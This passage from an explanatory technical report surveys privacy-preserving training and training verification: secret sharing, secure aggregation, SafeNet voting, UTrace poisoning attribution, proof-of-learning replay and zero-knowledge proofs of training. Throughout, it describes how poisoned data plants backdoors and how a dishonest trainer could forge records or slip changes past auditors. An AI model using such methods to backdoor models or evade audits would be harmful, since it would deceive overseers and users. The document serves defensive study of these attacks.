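|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, x | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Number from the letter, y | −3 | 7 | 4 |
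| Random number, a | 9 | −7 | 2 |
| Random number, b | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Their product, c | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Each server subtracts its piece of a from its piece of x and announces the result. The results are 1 and 3, so both servers learn that x − a = 4. In the same way, they learn that y − b = −1. This tells them nothing about x or y, because a and b are random and still secret. With d = x − a and e = y − b, simple algebra gives

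xy = c + db + ea + de

Server 1 puts its pieces into this formula and gets 3 + 4 − 9 − 4 = −6. Server 2 does the same but leaves out de, which only one server should add, and gets 7 + 16 + 7 = 30. The results are pieces of 24, which is 6 × 4. The servers can use them in the next calculation without putting them together.

Every multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages, and training even a small model takes billions of multiplications. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea) reports timings for ordinary training on split data, for comparison with its own method. The test used a network with about 135,000 weights that recognises items of clothing in small pictures. With four servers, one of which might cheat, each pass through the training pictures took 23 minutes and 280 gigabytes of traffic. Ten passes would take nearly four hours, whereas a laptop could do them in a minute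 or two with readable data.

Running time depends heavily on how much the suppliers trust the servers. For a simpler model, a pass took 152 seconds with two servers but only 2.6 seconds with three, on the assumption that at most one server was corrupt and that it followed the protocol while trying to learn secrets. Running time also depends on the connection between the servers. Rose and colleagues found that a trained image model took 0.83 seconds to classify one picture when the servers were on a fast local network, and two minutes with the delays of a long-distance connection. Servers run by independent companies are likely to be in different buildings, if not different cities, so the slower figure may be closer to real use.

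That model, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights. Rose and colleagues report 696 hours for a computation on split data that they compare to a full training run, and 2,734 hours if the servers might cheat. An ordinary GPU can train the model in under an hour. Piranha, a 2022 system that runs these protocols on GPUs, trained the image network VGG in a little over a day. These networks are small compared with language models, and training a model with billions of weights this way is not yet practical.

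### Federated learning and secure aggregation

Training takes much less computation if each supplier does it on its own computers. In federated learning, the developer sends every supplier the current weights. Each supplier trains on its own letters for a while and sends back an update, a list of changes to the weights. The developer averages the updates, applies the average to the weights and starts the next round. Balan and colleagues mention that Google used this method to improve autocorrection on Android keyboards without collecting what people typed.

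The updates can still reveal a lot about the letters, and a dishonest developer can sometimes reconstruct training records from them. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the developer learn only the total. Suppose three suppliers want to change a weight by 5, −2 and 3. Each pair of suppliers agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

- The first and second agree on 40, the first and third on 17, and the second and third on 9.
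- The first sends 5 + 40 + 17 = 62.
- The second sends −2 − 40 + 9 = −33.
- The third sends 3 − 17 − 9 = −23.

The random numbers cancel out, so the developer gets the correct total, 62 − 33 − 23 = 6. If a supplier's computer crashes before sending, the numbers no longer cancel. Practical protocols therefore give the other suppliers pieces of the missing secrets, which they can combine to correct the total. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published a widely used protocol in 2017 and reported that it less than doubled network traffic.

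Federated learning has also worked with much larger models than secret sharing has. In 2024 a system called Photon trained language models with up to 7 billion weights. But every supplier must be able to train the model on its own machines, which may be hard for a group of clinics. Every supplier also receives the weights, which the trainer in the invented example wants to keep secret. Secret sharing and enclaves can hide the weights from everyone except the trainer.

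Homomorphic encryption would let a single computer calculate with encrypted numbers, without other servers or trusted hardware. In a toy version, the secret key is 1,009, and the key holder encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of the key. The number 12 might become 12 + 57 × 1,009 = 57,525, and 30 might become 30 + 83 × 1,009 = 83,777. The computer adds the encrypted numbers and gets 141,302. The key holder divides this by 1,009 and gets a remainder of 42, which is 12 + 30. If the computer multiplies the encrypted numbers instead, the remainder is 360, which is 12 × 30.

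This toy version is easy to break. Secure versions add a small random error to every number. The errors grow with each multiplication, and the computer has to run a very slow operation to shrink them. As a result, homomorphic encryption is usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of times slower than ordinary calculation. It can be useful for adding up updates or running a small trained model, but not for training a language model on a million letters.

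### Hidden contributions also hide poison

A supplier can poison its training data if nobody can inspect it. SafeNet tested this with 20 data owners who jointly trained a model on split data to tell a handwritten 1 from a 7. One owner added 100 pictures of a 1 with a white dot in the corner, labelled as 7s. The trained model classified every test picture of a 1 with the dot as a 7. It was still about 99 per cent accurate on normal pictures, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

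The servers could in principle run a poison filter on the split data, but this would be very slow, and the filters often fail even on readable text. With secure aggregation, the developer can't compare one supplier's update with the others because it sees only the total.

A partial remedy is to make each supplier prove that its update lies within agreed bounds. Suppose honest updates change a weight by no more than 1. If the developer averages nine updates, a dishonest supplier can move the average by 10 by sending 90. If each supplier has to prove in zero knowledge that its change is no larger than 1, the dishonest one can move the average by only about 0.11 per round. Rose and colleagues cite two systems for checking hidden contributions, ACORN and HOLMES. ACORN validates the inputs to secure aggregation, and HOLMES tests the statistical distribution of hidden data.

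Bounds on update size work well against a supplier that tampers with its update directly. They are much less effective against one that follows the procedure but has 250 poisoned letters in its data, because its updates will be about the same size as other suppliers' updates. Tighter bounds would slow the attack, but they would also restrict a supplier whose letters are legitimately unusual.

### SafeNet's vote among separate models

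SafeNet defends against poisoned data by keeping each owner's data separate. Each owner trains its own model and sets aside some of its data for testing (a tenth in the experiments). It then splits the model and the test data into pieces for the servers. The servers measure every model's accuracy on everyone's test data, without seeing the models or the data, and discard any model below an agreed threshold. When a user asks a question, the remaining models vote and the servers reveal the most common answer.

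A backdoored model usually passes the accuracy test. The protection comes from the vote, because a poisoned owner can corrupt only its own model.

In the experiment with handwritten digits, the same backdoor never succeeded against SafeNet with up to nine of the 20 owners poisoned. In the clothing test, SafeNet resisted the backdoor with up to four of the ten owners poisoned. It did less well when attackers targeted particular pictures that were already hard for the models to classify. A single poisoned owner could then get 32 per cent of those pictures misclassified, compared with 100 per cent under ordinary joint training.

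SafeNet is also much faster to train, because the owners do the heavy computation on readable data. The servers needed about six minutes for the clothing models, compared with nearly four hours for ten passes of joint training. Prediction is slower, at 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because every model has to run.

In the invented example, suppose two of the nine suppliers are corrupt and their models always vote for the same wrong answer. A wrong majority needs five votes, so at least three of the seven honest models have to make the same mistake. If each is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and independently of the others, the chance is

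1 − 0.95⁷ − 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ − 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.0038

or about 0.4 per cent. This assumes a question with two possible answers, such as whether a referral is urgent. The same calculation for other numbers of corrupt suppliers gives:

| Corrupt suppliers, of nine | Honest models that must err | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 0.4% |
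| 3 | 2 of 6 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 23% |
| 5 | none | 100% |

*SafeNet* proves a general theorem that the vote can tolerate fewer than m(1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p)) corrupt owners, where m is the number of owners and p is the honest models' error rate. Here that means up to four corrupt suppliers. Tolerating four doesn't make the vote safe, though, because nearly a quarter of the answers could be wrong. With two, the theorem guarantees only that the vote is right about 80 per cent of the time. The exact calculation gives a much higher figure, because the theorem uses a rough approximation that works for any number of owners.

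Both results assume that the models make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. All nine suppliers may lack letters about the same rare disease, and an ambiguous letter will be hard for all nine models. If the honest models all failed on exactly the same questions, the vote would be wrong 5 per cent of the time, over ten times the calculated rate.

Partial correlation can be even worse. Suppose a tenth of questions are hard, and each honest model gets half of those wrong and all the easy ones right. Each model still has an error rate of 5 per cent. But on a hard question, the chance that at least three of the seven honest models are wrong is 99/128, or about 77 per cent. The vote therefore fails on 7.7 per cent of all questions, and an attacker who can choose the question will choose a hard one to get the 77 per cent failure rate. A single honest model would do better than the vote, but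 the hospital doesn't know which suppliers are honest.

Shared mistakes can also be expected with language models, because each supplier has far too few letters to train one from scratch, so all nine would probably fine-tune the same public model. SafeNet allows a shared starting model and is much faster with one, but its guarantees then hold only if nobody has tampered with that model. A backdoor in it could appear in all nine copies, and voting would not remove it.

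The SafeNet researchers tested only models that choose among fixed categories. Voting on free text is harder, because nine models asked to summarise a letter will write nine different summaries. The models could instead vote on each successive word fragment, but the servers would then have to run all nine models on split data for every fragment.

Separate training also lowers accuracy somewhat. On a harder set of pictures, SafeNet was right 62.8 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for a model trained on everyone's data together. The accuracy it could guarantee fell to 51.9 per cent when one owner's data was poisoned and 39.8 per cent when two owners' data was.

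### Tracing an attack to a supplier

Rose and colleagues designed UTrace, a system that lets data owners train one model together. When a user reports a wrong answer, UTrace identifies which owner's data contributed most to it.

UTrace works by comparing gradients. A record's gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on that record. Training on a poisoned record should push the weights in a direction that makes the reported wrong answer more likely, so UTrace measures how closely the record's gradient matches the wrong answer's gradient. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a model with only two weights, if the wrong answer's gradient is (6, 8), a record with gradient (3, 4) scores 1 and a record with gradient (4, −3) scores 0.

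A model changes during training, so UTrace makes the comparison at several saved stages, called checkpoints, and adds up the results. For a training record z and a reported wrong answer ẑ, the score is

I(z, ẑ) = Σₜ ηₜ · cos(gₜ(z), gₜ(ẑ))

where gₜ is the gradient at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the size of the training steps at that point. A supplier's score is the average of its k highest-scoring records. Averaging all its records would hide a few hundred poisoned ones among thousands of clean ones. In the picture experiments, k = 32 worked well. If one supplier had sent all 250 poisoned letters, they could easily fill its top 32 places.

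The servers store compressed gradients during training, so the suppliers can delete their letters afterwards. If the servers kept 1,000 numbers per letter at each of ten checkpoints, the gradients for the whole dataset would take up about 42 gigabytes. The calculation runs on split data and reveals only a ranking of the suppliers and a list of those whose scores exceed a threshold, so nobody learns anything about individual records.

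Rose and colleagues tested UTrace with ten data owners, one to four of them malicious. Against a simple image backdoor, it flagged at least 95 per cent of the malicious owners and almost none of the innocent ones. In a test with film reviews, where the trigger was a style of writing, it caught 81 per cent. Camel, an earlier system that estimates what the model would be like without each owner's data, caught only 5 per cent. Camel has trouble when several owners hold similar poisoned data, because removing one owner's share leaves the backdoor in place.

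UTrace did poorly against attacks in which every poisoned picture was correctly labeled and only slightly altered. Against one of these, Witches' Brew, it flagged the guilty owner in half of the tests that had only one, and it flagged none in the tests that had four. It still always ranked a guilty owner first, so an investigator could use the ranking to decide where to start. The earlier approach did better than UTrace against another of these attacks, Sleeper Agent.

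Once the servers have stored the gradients, an investigation takes less than four minutes on a local network. With protection against cheating servers, it takes about six hours over a long-distance connection. Preparing the gradients for 50,000 small pictures took 374 hours, or 1,372 hours with that protection. Preparing them for a million letters and a language model would take far longer.

The method can be used only after somebody notices a wrong answer. It assumes that most of the owners are honest and that the person reporting the wrong answer is too, since a malicious user could invent a report to incriminate an innocent supplier. If UTrace points to one of the nine suppliers, the hospital can insist that an auditor inspect that supplier's letters, and the signed Merkle root prevents the supplier from swapping in clean ones.

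## Checking a training run by repeating samples of it

An enclave's record of a training run is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. An auditor who doesn't want to depend on the host's hardware can repeat some of the training on other machines and compare the results with the trainer's record. This method, called replay, works because the same starting weights, batch, settings and random numbers should give the same new weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the auditor usually repeats only a few segments.

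### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, set out a detailed procedure for replay. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove who had trained it, and a company that outsources training to be able to check the work. The trainer does the following:

1. Draw the starting weights at random, using a published method.
2. At every step, record which examples are in the batch, a hash of them, and the settings.
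3. Save a checkpoint of the weights every k steps.
4. Encrypt the record so that only the auditor can read it, then sign it and publish it with a date.

The auditor then checks the record:

1. Test whether the starting weights look random.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
3. For each pass through the data, choose the Q segments in which they moved furthest.
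4. Ask for the data used in those segments and compare them with the recorded hashes.
5. Repeat the k steps of each chosen segment, starting from the recorded checkpoint.
6. Reject the record if any result is further than a tolerance, δ, from the next recorded checkpoint.

If the trainer started from an existing model instead of random weights, it also has to supply a record for that model.

The auditor checks the segments where the weights move most, because honest training usually changes them a little at a time, while a forger's shortcut tends to cause a jump. Checking only these segments saves work, but the trainer knows the rule and could train honestly in them and invent the rest, as long as the weights move less in the invented segments.

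The test for random starting weights is quite sensitive. In experiments with two image models, it rejected ResNet-20's weights after an average of seven training steps and ResNet-50's after one.

### Why the same calculation gives different results

Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it stores as 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it stores as 101. A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of parallel calculations and then combines the partial sums. Different kinds of GPU divide the work differently, and even a single GPU may combine the parts in a different order each time.

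These differences are tiny at first, but they grow because every training step builds on the one before. Jia and colleagues measured them on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step of ResNet-20 gave an error of 0.001, but repeating the whole run of 78,000 steps gave an error of 0.96, which is practically a different model. The auditor therefore has to restart from the trainer's checkpoints.

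Software settings that force a fixed order of calculation reduced the whole-run error to 0.57 for ResNet-20, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They didn't help with ResNet-50. Later, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical weights every time they repeated a run on the same type of GPU, but a different model when they changed the type.

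### How the tolerance lets forgeries through

An auditor who can't reproduce a result exactly has to accept results that are close enough. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid record as

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

where θᵢ is one set of recorded weights, xᵢ is the data the trainer claims to have used next, g is the training procedure, d is a measure of distance and ε is the tolerance. Any θᵢ₊₁ within the tolerance passes, even if the trainer produced it in some other way.

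A dishonest trainer can exploit this repeatedly. Suppose repeating a segment honestly can change the result for a certain weight by up to 0.001, and the auditor allows a difference of 0.002. The trainer could add 0.001 to the weight in each of 1,000 segments. Every segment would pass, because the auditor starts each one from the trainer's own checkpoint, but by the end the weight would have moved by 1.

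*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reviews several ways to forge a whole training record. In the crudest, the trainer claims that the finished weights were the random starting weights, so no training was needed. The test for randomness catches this, but a forger can choose starting weights that pass the test and are still close to the finished ones.

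A forger can also make up training data. Each batch pushes the weights in some direction, so the forger makes small, carefully chosen changes to real examples until they form a batch that pushes the weights from one invented checkpoint towards the next. An auditor who repeats the step will get the expected result, even though the model was never trained on this data.

Forged data weaken any claim about what a model did or didn't learn from. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) considers whether a developer could use the same kind of record to prove that it had removed somebody's data from a model, and concludes that removal isn't always well defined. If a patient withdraws her letter, the developer might produce a record that leads to the same weights without it. If two different datasets lead to the same weights within the tolerance, neither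 record shows whether the model learned from her letter. Choi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which forged records for small networks supported false claims about their training data.

Even clean, genuine data can be dangerous if the trainer chooses its order. Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 4, and each training step moves it halfway towards the value in the next record. If the records are 0 and then 8, the weight goes to 2 and then to 5. If 8 comes first, it goes to 6 and then to 3. With thousands of records, an attacker has many orders to choose from and can pick batches that push the weights where it wants. Replay doesn't detect this, because the trainer did train on those records in that order.

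Jia and colleagues had argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model. Several later papers found otherwise, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). Choi and colleagues adopt a stricter replay test from that paper. For each segment, the test divides the distance between the auditor's and trainer's resulting weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved by 10 and the two results are 0.2 apart, the relative error is 2 per cent. This stops a forger from hiding a large relative error in a segment where the weights barely moved, but the auditor still needs a tolerance for error.

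Choi and colleagues also wanted to stop a new kind of attacker, a developer hiding its use of forbidden data. A thief who wants to claim a model as his own gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training, but this developer may be willing to pay much more than that.

### Seeds that the trainer cannot choose alone

Their remedy for forged data and reordering is to take the random choices away from the trainer. The trainer hashes every record, adds a number r of its own, and hashes the result to get the seed:

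s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

A public program turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. The trainer can't adjust a record to push the weights in a particular direction, because changing one letter of the text changes the seed, the starting weights and the whole order. If the developer has already published a Merkle root of its data, it can use that root instead of the long list of hashes.

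Choi and colleagues have not proved that this rules out forgery. They knew of no way to create data that would push the model's weights in the desired direction whatever those weights were, but someone may find one.

The developer also has some control over the order of the data, because it picks r. This is meant to let it repeat an experiment with different seeds. With 32 bits, r has about 4.3 billion possible values, and working out the order that each one gives takes far less computation than training. In the invented example, an average order would put 25 of the 250 poisoned letters in the last tenth of a run. A developer that wanted the model to be less likely to forget the poison could probably find a value of r that puts about 59 there. It would be better for the auditor to supply r after the developer has committed to its data.

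### Testing whether a model has seen its declared data

Replay is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that an auditor could run on every segment. They used the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For a text d and weights W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average error on unseen texts − error on d

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, memorisation of each segment's texts was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then gradually declined. The same pattern appeared in public models with up to one billion weights and was clearer in the larger ones, though it weakened towards the end of training. An auditor can look for the pattern using only 1 per cent of the texts. Choi and colleagues estimate that their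 new tests take 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training run, not counting replay.

The tests were tried on simulated cheating. In one case the trainer joined two runs, reporting the beginning of one and the end of the other to hide the data used at the start of the second. The weights jumped where the runs met, and the model showed no memorization of the texts it had supposedly been trained on before that point. A trainer could disguise the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints, each a mixture of the weights on either side. These checkpoints passed a check of the model's general performance but showed no sign of recent training on the declared texts.

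The tests also distinguished honest segments from ones in which the trainer had secretly left out as little as 5 per cent of the texts.

Secretly added data are harder to find because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test. Choi and colleagues added data to a single segment, either 50 per cent more text of the same kind or 5 per cent computer code. The memorisation test didn't detect the additions, but the weights moved unusually far, and replaying the segment exposed the difference. They say their protocol would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and that it can't yet detect inserted backdoors. If the training run in our example had 18 equal segments, 250 undeclared letters would make up only 0.4 per cent of one segment. A trainer could also edit the weights slightly by hand, or hide the extra movement by reporting a higher learning rate than the one it used.

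### Settling a dispute over a single step

Srivastava and colleagues instead eliminated the tolerance. Their scheme is called optimistic because nobody checks the training unless a customer becomes suspicious. The customer then asks an auditor to repeat the entire run.

The trainer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree from the hashes of their checkpoints. If the roots match, the training was as declared. If they don't, the two parties work down their trees to find the earliest checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons. A judge can then find out who is wrong by repeating only the segment just before that checkpoint, even if the judge doesn't have enough compute to repeat the whole run. A trainer that refuses to answer fails the audit.

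This check works only if honest parties get exactly the same weights on different GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues have both parties calculate with extra digits and round the result after each layer of the model, which removes most of the differences. But suppose they round to whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU gets 2.4999 while the auditor's gets 2.5001. The trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3, and their models diverge from then on.

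The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, but only when its result is near the midpoint between two numbers. In this case it records "down", so the auditor also rounds down and gets 2. The trainer must not record every rounding. If its GPU got 1.9999 and the auditor's got 2.0001, the trainer would round to 2 and record "up", and the auditor would then round up to 3.

The method was tested on three types of NVIDIA GPU by training ResNet-50 from scratch on small images and fine-tuning GPT-2 on Shakespeare. Every pair of GPUs produced identical weights, and the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step. In the prototype, logging made the trainer's run take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor's 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

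The logs are large because the trainer can't predict which roundings the auditor will need. They took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 megabytes for ResNet-50. At that rate, ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, would produce about 7.5 terabytes of logs over the 100 passes through the pictures. But saving all of GPT-2's weights at every step would have taken 2.78 gigabytes each time, about 140 times as much as its log.

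The auditor follows the trainer's rounding decisions, so a dishonest trainer might choose them to suit itself. Srivastava and colleagues point out that it could still only produce models trained on the declared data with the declared settings, and say that there are few close calls. But 25 corrections a step add up to almost two million over the whole ResNet-50 run, so any protection depends on each one having little effect. They found that GPU differences changed the model much less than shuffling the data did, and conclude that a customer who would accept any random order of the data should accept these models too. This is reasonable for random differences, but the reordering attack suggests that deliberate ones could do more harm, and Srivastava and colleagues leave the effects of manipulated logs to future research.

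### What the auditor gets to see

Ordinary replay requires the auditor to have the weights and the data, so anyone who can repeat the last segment can keep a copy of the finished model. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor receives the data, code and checkpoints and keeps them safe. Srivastava and colleagues note that a developer with a closed model could only use auditors it was willing to show the weights to.

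Jia and colleagues let the trainer withhold the data until the auditor asks for particular segments. How much this hides depends on the number of passes through the data. If the auditor repeats a fraction f of each of E passes, the share of the data it can expect to see is

1 − (1 − f)^E

In the invented example, an auditor who repeats 5 per cent of a single training pass sees about 52,000 letters. If training makes twenty passes, each in a different order, and the auditor repeats 5 per cent of each, the auditor sees about 673,000 letters, or 64 per cent of the total.

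The developer had agreed to show the auditor the letters but not the weights. It could put the weights on the isolated computer that holds the letters and let only the replay program read the weights. Choi and colleagues suggest something similar, using a computing cluster that both sides trust. Before the check, only hashes would leave the trainer's premises. It is difficult to find a cluster that both sides trust, because whoever controls it could steal the weights or fake the result.

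### Proving the sampled steps in zero knowledge

The trainer could instead repeat the sampled steps itself and prove that it did so correctly. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way of doing this for very large language models. They were thinking of governments that want to check that a company has kept its training below an agreed amount of computing. The procedure has five stages:

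1. **Commitment.** The trainer publishes a hash of its training specification (the architecture, the settings and the rules for choosing batches) and Merkle roots of the data and the starting weights. The auditor then chooses some records at random, and the trainer proves that it has carried out one step on them as specified.
2. **Hashes of intermediate values.** At every step, the GPUs also hash six large tables of numbers from each layer of the model. The trainer publishes the hashes in a chain, so that it can't change an old one later.
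3. **Network observation.** A device on the cables between the computers hashes the messages that pass through. Otherwise the trainer could publish consistent hashes for a training run that never took place.
4. **Challenge.** Before the run, the auditor commits to a secret random number. It reveals the number only after the chain is complete, and the number determines which steps the trainer has to prove.
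5. **Proof.** The trainer loads the stored weights, repeats the chosen step and feeds the results to a program that produces a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the numbers match the published hashes and the observed messages, and that the sampled calculations are correct.

The auditor learns the number of layers and the approximate size of the model, but doesn't see the data, the weights or the rest of the specification. Proofs usually replace a GPU's arithmetic with a whole-number approximation. In this design the proof would cover the GPU's actual arithmetic, including rounding, so the trainer has to make every step exactly repeatable.

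Proving every multiplication in a step would be far too slow, so the auditor samples within each step as well. It checks 4,605 entries from the result of each large multiplication. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about one in 10²⁰. But if only 100 entries are wrong in a result with 33.5 million, the auditor has about a 1.4 per cent chance of finding one. The researchers rely on the hashes and the network device to catch small changes that spread to later results, and they don't know how small a change could still be useful to a cheat.

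Most of the costs are estimates for a $100 million run of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's language model with 405 billion weights.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured, but on a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs; longer texts cost more |
| Hashing the intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for an improved program; a simpler one adds 1.6–3.3% |
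| Storing recent weights | under 0.1% | Estimated |
| Proving the sampled steps | 0.33% | Estimated from an assumed proving speed and an assumed mix of challenges |
| Total overhead | about 2–10% | Estimated |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | 36 months | Estimated |

The overhead could easily be higher, because it was measured for a way of dividing the model among GPUs that needs little extra work to make repeatable. Developers of very large models usually combine this with a second method, which splits each layer among the GPUs in one machine. The repeatable settings tested for that method cut communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent. The researchers expect that a purpose-built program would solve this problem, but nobody has written one.

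The 36-month figure is even less certain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen unsolved problems, so the "is possible" in their title is a prediction. The riskiest problem concerns backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to change each weight. Nobody has yet proved this calculation in zero knowledge for a full language model using a GPU's own arithmetic. The researchers propose a first test on a model with a million weights and say that a negative result would force them to redesign the protocol.

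The design also leaves out many of the methods developers now use to train their best models. It doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, because those parts are selected during the run. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training material, or runs that span several data centres. The network device can't monitor traffic between GPUs in the same machine. The researchers describe these as extensions they can add later, but until then a developer could fully prove the first phase of training without proving the second.

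Even exact replay may have to allow for some errors, because hardware occasionally changes a number without anyone noticing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such faults in a run of this size. They don't yet know how to distinguish these faults from tampering, so a careful cheat might pass off deliberate changes as accidental.

### How many steps the auditor has to check

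Suppose the training takes a million steps, and the auditor checks k of them at random after the trainer has committed to its record. If the trainer tampered with a fraction α of the steps, the chance that the auditor misses them all is about (1 − α)^k. With 3,000 checks and tampering in 0.1 per cent of the steps, this is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent, so the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the trainer.

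| Altered steps, of a million | Chance that 3,000 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 53% | 12,000 |
| 10 | 3% | 259,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 950,000 |

These figures assume that the auditor always recognises an altered step when it checks one. Sampling works well against a trainer that skips work throughout the run, but not against one that needs only a single change. The trainer could replace the weights with those of another model in one step, then train honestly to the end. The auditor might notice such a large jump by comparing checkpoints, without replaying any steps. A small edit that adds a backdoor might not stand out, in which case the auditor would catch it only by happening to sample that step.

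The June 2026 proposal makes these checks possible without revealing the data, but they are still expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000, so proving 3,000 would cost $42 million. Their 0.33 per cent figure covers only ten full steps and 10,600 cheaper checks that each cover part of a step. If 1,000 steps were altered, ten full steps would have only a 1 per cent chance of including any of them.

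Catching a trainer that has lied about the size of its dataset takes much less work. If the trainer secretly used ten times as much data as it declared, nine out of ten randomly chosen training examples would be missing from the committed set, and an auditor who checked two would have a 99 per cent chance of finding a missing one. If the trainer secretly added 250 letters to the declared 1,048,576, the auditor would have to check about 19,000 examples for the same chance.

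## Proving facts about training in zero knowledge

An auditor who reruns only a sample of training steps can miss a single altered one, and in ordinary replay the auditor has to see the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would cover every step without revealing either. Cryptographers can already produce such proofs for small models, but proving the training of a language model from scratch would take far too long. Some researchers therefore prove properties of the finished model, which is much faster but does not show how it was trained.

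### What the trainer has to prove

In 2023 Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, set out the claim in words. The trainer has a model that matches one commitment and a dataset that matches another, and it got the model by running a declared algorithm on that dataset. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write the same claim as equations. With a random seed added, the equations are:

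- C₁ = Com(W, r₁)
- C₂ = Com(D, r₂)
- C₃ = Com(s, r₃)
- W = Train(D, s)

W stands for the weights, D for the data and s for the seed. Com is the commitment method, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are long random numbers that keep the committed values hidden. Everyone sees the three commitments and the training program, Train, including its settings, but only the trainer sees W, D, s and the random numbers.

The trainer has to prove that it knows values satisfying all four equations, a requirement cryptographers call knowledge soundness. Proving only that such values exist would be worthless with some commitments. If a commitment hides its contents perfectly, every possible dataset has some random number that would give the published value, even though nobody can find that number. A suitable dataset would therefore always exist, whatever the trainer had done.

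ZKBoost, which proves the training of decision trees, needs no random seed because its training procedure makes no random choices. Training a language model does involve random choices, and a trainer that controls the random numbers can sometimes hide a backdoor in those numbers.

### One training step by hand

Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. It multiplies the number of symptoms listed in a letter about the patient by a single weight, currently 4. One letter lists 3 symptoms, and the patient stayed 10 days. The model predicts 4 × 3 = 12 days, which is 2 too many. The gradient is the error times the number of symptoms, or 2 × 3 = 6. If the learning rate is 0.1, the new weight is 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3.4.

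The trainer wants to convince the auditor that it did this calculation correctly, without revealing any of the numbers except the learning rate. To avoid decimals, it records the new weight in tenths, as 10 × 4 − 6 = 34.

ZKBoost uses a more elaborate version of the following method. The auditor picks a secret number, say 7. For each hidden value, the trainer gets a random number called a mask, and the auditor gets a tag equal to the mask plus 7 times the value. A protocol called vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE) distributes these numbers without revealing the 7 to the trainer or the masks and values to the auditor.

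| | Trainer's value | Trainer's mask | Auditor's tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 4 | 5 | 33 |
| Symptoms | 3 | 8 | 29 |
| Days in hospital | 10 | 6 | 76 |
| Prediction | 12 | 10 | 94 |
| Gradient | 6 | 11 | 53 |

The random mask stops the auditor from working out a value from its tag. The tag also stops the trainer from changing the value. To turn the 4 into a 5, the trainer would need a mask that still gave 33, and it can't calculate one without knowing the 7.

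The auditor can add and subtract using the tags alone. The error is the prediction minus the actual days, so its tag is 94 − 76 = 18. The trainer's mask for the error is 10 − 6 = 4, and 4 + 7 × 2 is also 18. Similarly, the new weight's tag is 10 × 33 − 53 = 277.

For a multiplication, the trainer has to send two more numbers. To prove that 4 × 3 = 12, it sends 5 × 8 = 40 and 4 × 8 + 3 × 5 − 10 = 37. The auditor checks that

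33 × 29 − 7 × 94 = 40 + 7 × 37

Both sides are 299. If the trainer had entered 13 as the prediction, the tag would have been 101 and the left side 250. The trainer could make the right side match by sending different numbers, but only if it guessed the 7. To prove that 2 × 3 = 6, the trainer sends 32 and 17, and the auditor checks that 18 × 29 − 7 × 53 and 32 + 7 × 17 are both 151.

In the full protocol, the trainer adds fresh random numbers to the 40 and the 37, because the auditor could otherwise work backwards from them. Both sides also keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that a large tag doesn't suggest a large value. If the prime is 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance of a false multiplication going undetected is about one in 10¹⁸.

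The auditor now knows that the new weight follows correctly from the old weight and some letter. To prove training, the trainer must also show that the letter is in the committed dataset, that the seed selected it for this step, and that the old weight came from the previous step.

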